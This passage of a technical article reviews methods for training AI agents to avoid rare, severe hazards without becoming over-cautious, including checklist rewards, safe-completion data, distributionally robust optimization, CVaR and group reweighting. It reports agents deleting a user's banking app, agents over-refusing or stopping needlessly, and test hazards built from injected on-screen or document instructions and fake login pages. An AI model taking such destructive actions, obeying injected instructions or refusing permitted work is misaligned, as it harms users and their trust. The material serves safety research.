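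They graded each attempt with a checklist written for the task instead of a single verdict. The checklist could cover which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave them, and how safe and how helpful its answer to the user was. The weights depended on the type of task, with helpfulness getting at least two thirds of the total weight on benign tasks and none on harmful ones.

The researchers compared this reward with a simpler rule that rewarded the agent for refusing without using any tools on harmful tasks, using only safe tools on sensitive tasks, and using any tool on benign tasks. They also compared it with training the agent to imitate safe examples from a different model. The average risk in the table combines four safety benchmarks. Tool-use accuracy measures how well the agent chooses and calls tools for ordinary requests.

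| Model | Training | Average risk | Tool-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| | Checklist reward | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| | Simple rule | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| | Imitating safe examples | 39.1% | 57.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| | Checklist reward | 28.2% | 71.0% |
| | Simple rule | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| | Imitating safe examples | 36.8% | 65.0% |

Qwen3-8B thus lost only about 4 points of tool-use accuracy when it was trained by reinforcement learning on a mix with 85% harmful tasks. GLM-4.7-Flash gained slightly with the checklist but collapsed under the simple rule, producing repetitive text or failing to call tools. It also collapsed when the reward came from a general safety classifier. Loye and colleagues repeated both collapsed runs with two more random seeds and got the same result.

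Under the simple rule, an agent that refuses every task in this mix and never uses a tool gets the full reward on 2,000 of 2,353 tasks, or 85% of the maximum. Group-relative training can't correct this, because eight refusals of the same benign task all get zero, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. This may have contributed to the collapse, but it can't be the whole explanation. The two Qwen models in the study kept using tools under the same rule, and repetitive text is a different failure from refusing. The researchers infer from the collapse that GLM is more sensitive to reward design.

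Every run used the same 2,353 tasks, so the study cannot show what a smaller harmful share would have done. Removing the helpfulness part of the reward when training Qwen3-8B lowered tool-use accuracy by another 2 points, to 77.4%. None of the benchmarks consisted of harmless requests that look harmful, so the small loss in tool-use accuracy does not rule out a larger rise in over-refusal.

One of their examples closely resembles the file agent. A user asks an agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a full phone. Agents trained with the simple rule, the safety classifier or imitation deleted a camera app and a banking app. The agent trained with the checklist asked the user which apps to remove. The researchers count this as recognizing the risk, and asking was surely better than deleting a banking app on a guess. But the agent's written reasoning gives another motive. It believed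 it couldn't find out how large the apps were, so it never called the search tool, which had shown the other agents each app's size and when the user last opened it. Like a file agent that asks without first looking at the access log, it skipped an easy check that could have helped it ask a more useful question.

### Hazards that leave a safe way to finish

An agent can sometimes respond to a hazard better than by refusing or asking. For example, an agent told to free disk space may find a folder with a "do not delete" note beside 50 gigabytes of old installers. It can leave the folder alone and delete the installers. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built training data around such cases for SCOPE, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

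The researchers began with ordinary tasks, such as entering a formula in a spreadsheet. Separate language models wrote the task, set up the files, wrote a program to grade the result, and produced one correct outcome and several plausible wrong ones. The researchers kept a task only if the grading program gave no marks to the untouched files, full marks to the correct outcome, and less than full marks to every wrong one.

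The next step was to add a hazard to some of these tasks without changing the goal or the grading program. There were five kinds of hazard:

- a deceptive pop-up window
- text on the screen telling the agent to do something the user had not authorized
- a fake copy of the website the agent needed
- login details unrelated to the task, together with a fake login page
- malicious instructions inside a note or document

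Each hazard was visible on the screen or in a file the agent could read, and the agent could always finish the task without triggering it. A detector checked after every action, so an agent could not trigger the hazard and then escape detection by hiding the evidence.

Because both versions of a task share a goal, an application and a grading program, an agent cannot learn to stop whenever it sees a certain kind of task. The only thing that separates the two versions is the hazard itself. An attempt at the hazardous version has the score

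r = r_c × r_s

Here r_c is the share of the task completed, from 0 to 1, and r_s is 1 if the agent never triggered the hazard and 0 if it did. For the file agent with a marked folder among the old installers, the scores would be:

| What the agent does | Completion | Safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the installers and leaves the marked folder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops without deleting anything | 0 | 1 | 0 |
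| Deletes everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping earns 0, so the product does not reward over-caution. However, destroying a folder that somebody needs also earns 0, because the product leaves out the severity, L. This would be dangerous with a hidden hazard. If somebody needs the files in 20% of training episodes and the agent has no clues, deleting earns 0.8 on average and stopping earns 0, so the agent learns to delete. The product suits tasks where the hazard is visible and there is a safe way to finish. For requests that are harmful in themselves, the researchers wrote refusals separately.

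They used the product's two conditions to choose demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, rather than using the product as a reward in reinforcement learning. From 914 tasks with hazards, they kept 460 demonstrations in which the agent recognized the hazard and still completed the task. They added 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks and 81 refusals. Examples with hazards, including the refusals, made up about 20% of the data, and refusals alone made up only 3%.

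### Refusals compared with safe completion

Kang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different combinations of these examples, using the same number of steps each time. They tested the resulting models on OSWorld, which has 361 ordinary computer tasks, and on OS-BLIND, which has 300 tasks where a benign instruction can lead to harm.

| Training examples | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm avoided |
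|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe completions | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals, in place of safe completions | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Most of the improvement in avoiding harm came from the 81 refusals. Without them, the agent avoided harm 13.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% with the full mix. But OS-BLIND counts any outcome without harm as a success, even if the agent refused a task it could have completed safely or failed by accident. Some of the 66.3% may therefore reflect over-caution.

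The last two rows give the best evidence on usefulness. If the researchers replaced the safe completions one for one, about a fifth of the examples in both mixes contained a hazard. The agents avoided harm about equally often, but the agent shown only refusals completed 6.5 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. With 361 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Treating the scores as independent, the gap is a little under two standard errors of the difference. Each mix had only one training run, so the result is suggestive and needs repeating.

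In a final stage, the researchers trained the full-mix agent by reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone. The agent completed more ordinary tasks (54.2%, up from 49.7%), while its rate of avoiding harm fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. So its caution did not quickly adjust to training without hazards. But this stage was short, with at most 100 rounds of 32 attempts, and longer training might have reduced its caution further.

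### Two causes of over-caution

An agent might be over-cautious because training made hazards seem more common than they are. The odds calculation describes this cause, which matters when the agent can't be sure whether a hazard is present. Importance weights or a later correction can remedy it by making the agent's estimate of hazard frequency more accurate.

Over-caution can also arise when the examples or rewards never show the agent how to finish safely. Suppose hazards make up a share q of the training examples, and in a fraction c of those the agent finishes the task safely, while in the rest it stops. A model that imitates the examples and recognizes the hazard, but sees nothing that separates the two groups, will stop with probability

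q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + qc] = 1 − c

Hazards' share of the training mix cancels out. If every example with a hazard ends in stopping, c is zero and the agent always stops, whether hazards fill 1% of the mix or 90%. Importance weights also cancel, because they scale both groups equally. Even a perfect estimate of p would not help, but new examples of safe completion would.

For visible hazards, the evidence favours this second explanation. When Kang and colleagues added hazards with safe completions to ordinary tasks, the agent's score on ordinary tasks rose by 4 points. When every added example was a refusal, increasing the number of refusals lowered the score by about 5 points (48.5% to 43.2%). Usefulness seems to have depended more on how many examples ended in stopping than on how many contained a hazard. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, look-alikes halved over-refusal. This fits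 the same explanation, because look-alikes show a model how to help when a request resembles a harmful one.

The Brazilian scan fits either explanation, because adding general data both made harmful requests less common in the mix and added examples of helping. None of these researchers ran the experiment needed to separate the two, which would keep the examples fixed and change only their weights, using several different estimates of p.

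They also tested few, if any, hazards that a model could not detect. A harmful request is usually recognizable from its wording, and Kang and colleagues deliberately made their hazards observable. The results therefore don't show how much a distorted frequency matters for hidden hazards, where theory predicts the strongest effect.

For visible hazards, the loss from over-caution depends mostly on how often the agent encounters harmless look-alikes in use. Suppose 5% of harmless folders (an invented figure) contain something that resembles a warning, such as a file with "final" in its name. An agent that asks about each of them adds a loss of about 0.05 per task, half the loss from deleting blindly. The frequency of look-alikes is much easier to measure than p. A sample of 3,000 representative episodes would contain about 150 look-alikes, with a typical sampling error of about 8%, but most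 likely no files that anybody needs.

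## How can an agent be trained without a single frequency estimate?

A developer who can't measure p can often still give a range for it. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) works with the range directly. The developer specifies a set of possible scenario distributions, called the ambiguity set, and looks for the policy with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in that set:

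min over π of [ max over P in 𝒫 of Σₛ P(s) · ℓ(π, s) ]

Here 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, and the sum is the earlier average loss with P in place of the true distribution. Instead of specifying one frequency, the developer must decide which frequencies the policy should do well under.

### Choosing the ambiguity set

The smallest possible set contains only the developer's estimate, which leaves nothing to maximize over. The objective is then the ordinary average loss with weights p̂/q.

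The largest set contains every mixture of the scenario types. The average loss under a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst type, so the worst mixture consists of that type alone. Training then minimizes the loss on whichever type the policy handles worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this objective, known as group DRO. In the file example, an agent without clues loses 1,000 on needed files if it deletes and 1 if it asks, so group DRO makes it ask whatever p is.

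Developers can also limit the mixtures. The method in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (2022) lets them choose the set of allowed group weights. For instance, if no group may have a weight above 1/k, training minimizes the average loss on the k worst groups.

Another option is to allow for error in an estimate. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) define the ambiguity set as all distributions within a distance ε of a reference distribution, using KL divergence as one of their distance measures. The reference can be the developer's estimate, and ε then reflects how wrong that estimate might be.

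With a single hazard, the worst distribution is always the one with the highest hazard frequency. The loss is at least 1 when somebody needs the files, because asking is the best the agent can do, and at most 1 when nobody needs them. Making the hazard more common therefore never lowers a policy's average loss. DRO then has the same solution as ordinary weighting with the top of the frequency range as the estimate.

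| Ambiguity set, with an estimate of 1 in 10,000 | Highest hazard frequency in the set | Agent without clues |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 1 in 10,000 | Deletes |
| KL divergence of at most 0.0005 | About 1 in 1,800 | Deletes |
| KL divergence of at most 0.002 | About 1 in 800 | Asks |
| All mixtures | 100% | Asks |

The robust agent switches from deleting to asking at a divergence of about 0.0014, where the highest frequency in the range reaches 1 in 1,000. A developer could also take the range from the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 clean episodes. That is the threshold for asking, so the robust agent asks if there have been fewer clean episodes and deletes if there have been more.

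The distance measure determines whether the set can include hazards that the reference leaves out. The KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that contains such a hazard, so the set excludes that distribution whatever the value of ε. The Wasserstein distance, which Sahu and Wells also use, depends on how far probability has to move between scenarios, so a set based on it can include new scenarios that resemble known ones.

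Sahu and Wells apply these sets to language models whose users have different preferences from the people who supplied the training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) does the same. Both report better results than non-robust training under such shifts, but neither tests shifts in how often a hazard occurs.

### The worst fraction of outcomes

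Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the formula, written here with α for the fraction:

CVaR(Z) = (1/α) · ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Z is the loss, and F⁻¹(u) is the level that a share u of outcomes stays at or below.

Suppose the file agent always deletes. In a million real tasks, 100 have a loss of 1,000 and the rest have none. The worst 1% of outcomes are 10,000 tasks with a total loss of 100,000, so the CVaR, which is the average loss over those tasks, is 10. Always asking has a CVaR of 1, so this objective favours asking. Over the worst 20%, the CVaR of deleting falls to 0.5, and the objective favours deleting.

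For an agent that always deletes, the calculation gives pL/α, as if the hazard were 1/α times as common. CVaR is a form of DRO whose ambiguity set lets each outcome count for at most 1/α times its share in the reference distribution. As α approaches zero, only the worst outcome matters, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) treats worst-case reinforcement learning as this limiting case of CVaR.

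CVaR still depends on frequencies, because the worst 1% of outcomes is defined relative to a distribution. If an agent always deletes, every outcome in the worst 1% of the unweighted 20% mix has a loss of 1,000. A developer who wants the worst 1% of outcomes on real tasks still needs weights based on an estimate of p.

A developer can also use CVaR to limit harm while training the agent for another goal, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* describes. If average harm from deletions is limited to 5 over the worst 1% of tasks, an agent without clues can delete in up to half of its tasks at the true hazard frequency. If the hazard were ten times as common, the agent could delete in only 5% of them.

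In language-model training, CVaR is usually applied to the model's own answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that added it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from scores that reflect people's preferences. That work aims to raise the average of the lowest scores. But if bad answers are rare, ordinary sampling finds few to learn from. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* addresses this by learning a separate sampling distribution that produces low-scoring answers more often, so it oversamples answers instead of scenarios.

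### Two rounds of group DRO

To train for the worst group, a developer has to know which group is worst, and that changes as the policy improves. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a weight for each group and adjust the weights during training. Each round has three steps:

1. Measure the policy's loss on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η · loss), then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
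3. Update the policy to reduce the weighted loss.

The constant η sets how quickly the weights respond. The published algorithm measures only one randomly chosen group per round to save computation, but the principle is the same.

Suppose the file agent faces three kinds of hazard. In each, somebody needs the files, and the sign of this is a note, a lock or a link from a current report. At first, the agent deletes 10% of the folders with notes, 30% of those with locks and 60% of those with links. Dividing all losses by 1,000 gives about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The weights start equal, and η is 2.

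In the first round, the multipliers are e^0.2 = 1.22, e^0.6 = 1.82 and e^1.2 = 3.32. After rescaling, the weights are 19%, 29% and 52%, so links get more than half of the weight in the next policy update. Suppose this update cuts the deletion rate for links from 60% to 20% and leaves the other rates unchanged. In the second round, the multipliers are then 1.22, 1.82 and 1.49.

| Hazard | Loss in round 1 | Weight after round 1 | Loss in round 2 | Weight after round 2 |
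|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.1 | 19% | 0.1 | 15% |
| Lock | 0.3 | 29% | 0.3 | 34% |
| Link | 0.6 | 52% | 0.2 | 51% |

Locks are now the worst group, but links still have the largest weight because the weights depend on the total loss over all rounds so far. That total is 0.6 for locks and 0.8 for links. If the losses stayed at their current values, the two weights would be equal after two more rounds, and locks would have the larger weight after that.

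This calculation does not use the frequency of any hazard. The weights would be the same even if links were a hundred times rarer than notes in real use. The developer only needs enough episodes of each kind to measure the losses.

Severity affects the weights only through the size of the losses. If deleting a linked folder were ten times as bad, its loss in the first round would be 6 instead of 0.6, and the multiplier would be e^12, or about 163,000. Links would have over 99.99% of the weight after one round. The scale of the losses therefore needs to be chosen as carefully as L was in ordinary weighting.

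With only these three groups, the agent could do perfectly well by always asking, and adding harmless folders as a fourth group doesn't change this. An agent that always asks has a loss of 1 on every group, and an agent that asks only when it sees a warning has a loss of 1 on the hazards. Their worst-group losses are equal, so the objective doesn't favour the second agent, though it is more useful. For visible hazards, the developer can fix this by subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss, which turns the objective into minimax regret.

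### Changing weights compared with fixed ones

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most of the training data:

- In Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- In CelebA, it has to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men (1,387 of 162,770 images).
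- In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and words such as "never" usually go with contradiction. The smallest group has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

Group DRO initially failed for the same reason that importance weights lose their effect. With standard settings, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so every group's training loss was close to zero and there was no worst group to improve. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group of test images was 41.1% both with and without group DRO.

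Group DRO worked once the researchers kept the model from fitting the training data so closely. With a strong L2 penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training. With early stopping instead, the figures were 88.3% and 25.0%. Agents that train on each episode only a few times may already be in a situation similar to early stopping.

The researchers also compared group DRO with fixed weights that gave every group an equal share of training. They tuned the settings for each method, which gave these accuracies:

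| Task | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Equal shares: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Equal shares achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks, but on MultiNLI they did slightly worse than ordinary training on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to equal shares overemphasizing the rare group, which the network learned at the expense of others. Group DRO avoids this by lowering a group's relative weight once its loss falls below that of the others. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

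There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting shares a solution with DRO when the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). But finding that weighting is as hard as solving the DRO problem itself. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so there may be no such weighting for them. In a small example with two data points, the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

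One refinement does use group size. Small groups are easier to memorize, so their training loss understates their loss on new cases. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tune. With C at 2, a hazard with 100 different episodes gets an extra 0.2 and one with 10,000 gets an extra 0.02. In a comparison that used a strong L2 penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The correction depends on how many examples the developer has, so it doesn't require an estimate of how common the hazard is in use.

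### Groups based on difficulty

Group DRO needs somebody to define the groups. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead use the model's results to define them in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, adds group weights to GRPO, which trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same task.

For each training problem, Prompt-GDRO tracks how often at least one of eight attempts is correct (pass@8). It sorts the problems into bins by this score, from 0–10% to 90–100%. A problem changes bins only when its score has clearly crossed a boundary, so chance variation doesn't keep moving it back and forth. The method keeps a running average of the loss for each bin and turns it into a weight with an exponential function, as in the hand calculation. It then multiplies the advantages of the attempts at that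 bin's problems by the weight.

The running average uses the mean loss per problem to correct for the size of the bins. Suppose one bin has 90 problems with a mean loss of 0.1 and another has 10 with a mean loss of 0.6. The total losses are 9 and 6, so weights based on totals would favour the easy bin because it is larger, while weights based on means favour the hard bin.

In place of the single worst bin, the method targets a smoothed version of the worst loss:

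(1/η) · ln( Σ_b e^(η · L_b) )

L_b is the mean loss in bin b. The result exceeds the largest L_b by at most (ln B)/η, where B is the number of bins. For the file agent's losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the result is 0.93 when η is 2 and 0.6001 when η is 20. The ideal weights at η = 2 are 19%, 29% and 52%, the same as after the first round worked by hand. A low η keeps some training on every bin, and raising it concentrates training on the bin with the highest loss.

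Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics problems and compared each run at its best checkpoint:

| Model size | pass@8 with GRPO | pass@8 with Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.74% | 55.68% | 9.74% |
| 4 billion | 56.31% | 63.70% | 13.13% |
| 8 billion | 62.04% | 67.60% | 8.96% |

In absolute terms, the gains are 5 to 7 percentage points. A smaller study measured the worst group directly. The share of problems solved there on a single attempt was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO on predefined classes of problems and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. With predefined classes, the weights collapsed onto about 12 groups, while in Prompt-GDRO they stayed spread over about 24.

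A companion method, Rollout-GDRO, keeps the mix of problems and changes how many attempts each one gets. In theory, the number of attempts should be proportional to the square root of the learning signal's variance between attempts. For example, if half of the problems have nine times the variance of the rest and the average is four attempts, the high-variance half should get six attempts each and the rest two. The relative gains in pass@8 were similar, at 10.64%, 10.59% and 9.20%.

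These results concern mathematics, and the grouping rule would need to change for rare catastrophic actions. If an agent deletes a needed folder in half of its attempts, the chance that it acts safely at least once in eight attempts (its pass@8) is 99.6%, which puts the hazard in the easiest bin. A developer would have to group hazards by how often all eight attempts are safe, which is 0.4% of the time for this agent.

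Prompt-GDRO also reweights the problems in a batch without drawing more of the hard ones, so the developer would still have to oversample hazards.

### Following a worst group that changes

In the hand calculation, links kept the largest weight after locks had become the worst group. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, designed a method called DUCB-OGD to reduce this kind of lag. It draws each training batch from one data source, such as code or mathematics, and chooses the source with the highest value of

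recent average loss + allowance for uncertainty

The average gives less weight to older batches because the model has changed since then. The allowance is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of batches from that source, also discounted by age. Suppose N is 50 and the discount is 1% per step. If the sampler draws nothing from the source for 100 steps, N falls to about 18 and the allowance grows by about 65%. The growing allowance eventually makes the sampler draw from the source again, even if its last known loss was low.

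Zang and colleagues compare the worst source's loss with the lowest achievable worst-source loss. They prove that the average gap between the two shrinks roughly in proportion to (K/T)^(1/4), for K sources and T steps, so halving it can take 16 times as many steps. No method that sees only the current batch can guarantee a better rate in general. The proof assumes convex losses, which language models don't have.

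They also counted how often the worst source changed during training. It changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 in preference training (where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and 20 in reinforcement learning. This is evidence against fixed weights, but it isn't strong, because the number ranged from 0 to 32 across the reinforcement learning runs and two sources with similar losses can swap places by chance.

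The next table shows accuracy on the worst source or test in the six main comparisons. The column for the best alternative includes fixed weights and other adaptive samplers from the paper's fuller results.

| Training and model | Uniform sampling | Best alternative | DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| Supervised, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
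| Preference, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% | 80.3% | 79.3% |
| Preference, Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8% | 80.2% | 77.4% |
| Reinforcement, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| Reinforcement, GLM4-9B | 77.9% | 82.6% | 84.9% |

DUCB-OGD beat uniform sampling in all six comparisons. In the fourth row, however, the best alternative, a set of fixed weights, beat DUCB-OGD by almost 3 points. The same way of setting fixed weights did worse than uniform sampling on Qwen2.5-3B (75.0% against 76.8%). Fixed weights can evidently work well, but the developer may not know in advance which models they will work for.

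Some of the gains are small or uncertain. Zang and colleagues repeated the preference training of Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds and found an average gain of 2.6 points over uniform sampling, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The GLM4-9B percentages are consistent with a test group of 86 questions, so the 7-point gain would be six questions. Average accuracy fell slightly in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. The method barely increased training time, from 21.90 seconds per step with uniform sampling to 21.94.

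The data sources covered skills such as mathematics, coding and common-sense reasoning. A rare, severe failure would be harder for the sampler to track. Suppose the file agent deletes 0.5% of needed folders, and each batch from this source has 32 episodes. About 85% of batches would contain no deletion and have an average loss of 1, which is the loss for asking. A batch with one deletion would have an average loss of about 32. The true average is 6, so the sampler would tend to draw too little from the source after a clean batch and too much after a bad one. Averaging over many batches would help, but would also make the sampler slower to respond to changes.

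### Worst-case inputs

Safety training for language models can also prepare for the worst-case inputs instead of the worst-case frequencies. In adversarial training, the developer searches for the small change to each training prompt that most worsens the model's behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. For the file agent, the developer might keep renaming a folder until the agent ignores the note inside.

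*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) identifies two sources of error in this approach. The search may miss the most damaging change, and a fixed set of prompts may represent real ones poorly. To reduce the second error, the paper uses another language model to generate new prompts of the kind that lead to harmful answers, then searches for damaging changes to these prompts.

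Training an agent on varied inputs within each scenario can make it more reliable at recognizing a visible hazard. It does not determine how often the agent should ask when it has no clues, because the balance between scenarios is still the one the developer set.

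## When do robust methods do worse than a rough estimate?

If the top of the developer's frequency range is too high, a robust method makes the agent over-cautious, and a rough estimate might have produced a better agent. Robust training can also fail by concentrating on episodes from which the agent can't learn anything useful.

### Three ranges for one hazard

Suppose the developer of the file agent is sure that p is at least 1 in 100,000 but less sure how high it could be. The agent has no clues, so it either always deletes or always asks. The table compares the two policies by their highest average loss and largest regret over the range. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for the same frequency, whereas in the maze experiments it was the shortfall from the best action in each task.

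| Highest plausible p | Highest loss: delete / ask | Largest regret: delete / ask | Worst-case loss favours | Minimax regret favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 / 1 | 0 / 0.99 | Deleting | Deleting |
| 0.0015 | 1.5 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.99 | Asking | Deleting |
| 0.01 | 10 / 1 | 9 / 0.99 | Asking | Asking |

In the first row, deleting is better at every frequency in the range, so any sensible criterion favours it. In the second row, deleting could do slightly worse than asking, but asking could lose nearly a full point per task if the hazard is as rare as 1 in 100,000.

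Both criteria amount to acting on a single frequency. For worst-case loss, as before, it is the top of the range. For a range from l to u, minimax regret favours asking when uL − 1 is greater than 1 − lL, which means that

(l + u)/2 > 1/L

It compares the midpoint of the range with the threshold. Since l is close to zero, the midpoint is about half of u, and the two criteria disagree only if u is between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. The lower end hardly affects the result, but a developer who uses either criterion still has to judge how high the frequency could be.

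A mistake in that judgement does the same harm as a mistake in a point estimate. If the true frequency is 1 in 10,000, an upper bound of 0.01 makes the agent ask every time and wastes 0.9 per task, whereas a point estimate five times too high does no harm. If the true frequency is 0.01 and the point estimate is 1 in 10,000, the point estimate does worse, because the agent deletes and loses 10 per task instead of the 1 it would lose by asking.

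Better evidence can remove the disagreement between the criteria. Suppose the agent can see recent edits, and use the same invented figures as before: half of the needed sets of files contain a recent edit, compared with 4% of the unneeded sets. If the agent asks only when it sees a recent edit, its average loss is about 0.05 at the bottom of the second range and 0.79 at the top, and its largest regret is about 0.04. This policy does better on both criteria than always asking or always deleting.

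### Chasing the grader's mistakes

Worst-case methods give the most weight to the episodes with the highest losses. Some are rare hazards, but others have high losses because the grader scored them wrongly. *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent* (Holland and Hamada, 2024) contrasts worst-case training, which emphasizes difficult examples, with classical robust statistics, which reduces their influence or removes them as outliers.

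Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, showed that outliers can make DRO inaccurate and unstable. They trained small networks on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,049 training cases for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. With DRO, accuracy jumped up and down during training and stayed below that of ordinary training. After they removed 1,000 cases that an ordinary model fitted badly, in five rounds of 200, DRO became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which made the results of ordinary training slightly worse and those of DRO much worse.

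The same thing can happen to the file agent. Suppose the training episodes occur at natural frequencies, but the grader wrongly records a catastrophe in 1 of every 2,000 harmless deletions. The apparent hazard frequency is then about 0.0006, six times the true one. Ordinary training still favours deleting, which has an apparent loss of 0.6. If the developer instead minimizes the average loss over the worst half of outcomes (CVaR with α = 0.5), the apparent loss from deleting is 1.2 and the agent learns to ask. With a correct grader, that loss would be 0.2.

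Zhai and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a small share of the highest-loss examples in each batch and apply DRO to the rest. They tested it on COMPAS, on the CelebA hair-colour task and on CivilComments, where a network has to recognize toxic comments. They trained all the methods without labels showing which group each example belonged to.

| Task | Ordinary training: average / worst group | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
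|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3% / 68.8% | 68.5% / 68.2% | 69.4% / 69.1% |
| CelebA | 95.0% / 53.9% | 82.8% / 66.4% | 92.9% / 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 92.0% / 64.6% | 89.1% / 63.9% | 90.5% / 68.0% |

Without trimming, CVaR improved accuracy on the worst group only on CelebA, where average accuracy fell by 12 points. With trimming, it did better than ordinary training on the worst group in all three tasks, though only barely on COMPAS.

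Trimming too much lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the best share to trim was 0.5%. That setting would be dangerous for the file agent at natural frequencies, because real hazards make up only 0.01% of its tasks and trimming could remove every episode in which the agent deleted something valuable. In the mix with 20% hazards, it would remove at most one hazard episode in 40. Trimming by loss is much safer after oversampling, but it still does not distinguish real catastrophes from false ones.

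Some high losses are real but unavoidable. Suppose some training episodes take place on a failing disk, where the user loses the files and the grader deducts 1,000 whatever the agent does. The highest loss is then 1,000 for every policy, so worst-case loss can't distinguish between them. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible result on a failing disk is also −1,000, which gives every policy zero regret there. But regret doesn't correct wrong grades, so if the grader records a harmless deletion as a catastrophe, the measured regret is 999. Regret also depends on a good estimate of the best possible result, which was missing in Keys and Chests.

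A third response is to soften the worst-case objective. Holland and Hamada combine an emphasis on high losses with a penalty for widely spread losses. They compared this with SharpDRO, an image-classification method that targets the level of image corruption with the highest loss. Earlier tests of SharpDRO had used only large networks, and only data in which the most corrupted images were the rarest. SharpDRO performed much worse with less expressive models, while the softer objective was competitive in many different settings.

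### Simple balancing as a rival

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped large networks only with strong regularization or early stopping. Even then, a simpler method may be enough.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared leading methods with plain balancing, which either discards examples from the larger groups and classes or reweights the data. Balancing matched the best worst-group accuracy, trained faster and added no settings to tune. These results favour balancing more than those of Sagawa and colleagues or Zang and colleagues, in which fixed weights did well in some comparisons and poorly in others.

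Idrissi and colleagues also found that knowing the groups matters more for choosing between trained models than for training them. Zhai and colleagues used test cases labelled by group to choose their settings and final models, and they describe choosing without such labels as very hard. A developer with limited time may therefore gain more from a good set of labelled hazard tests than from an adaptive training method.

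For a hidden hazard, though, equal shares of needed and unneeded files would train the file agent as if p were 50%.

### When minimax regret stops improving

Minimax regret has a different weakness. If no policy can reduce a scenario's regret below some level, the objective does not reward improvements in scenarios whose regret is already below that level.

Suppose the file agent meets both folders without clues and scratch folders it created. In the folders without clues, the lowest possible worst-case regret per task is 0.999, which the agent achieves by asking 99.9% of the time. If it also asks about 99.9% of its scratch folders, its regret there is 0.999 too. Learning to delete scratch files without asking would make the agent more useful, but it would not lower the maximum regret. A sampler that selects tasks with the highest regret can keep choosing the folders without clues, and the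 agent may keep asking about its scratch files.

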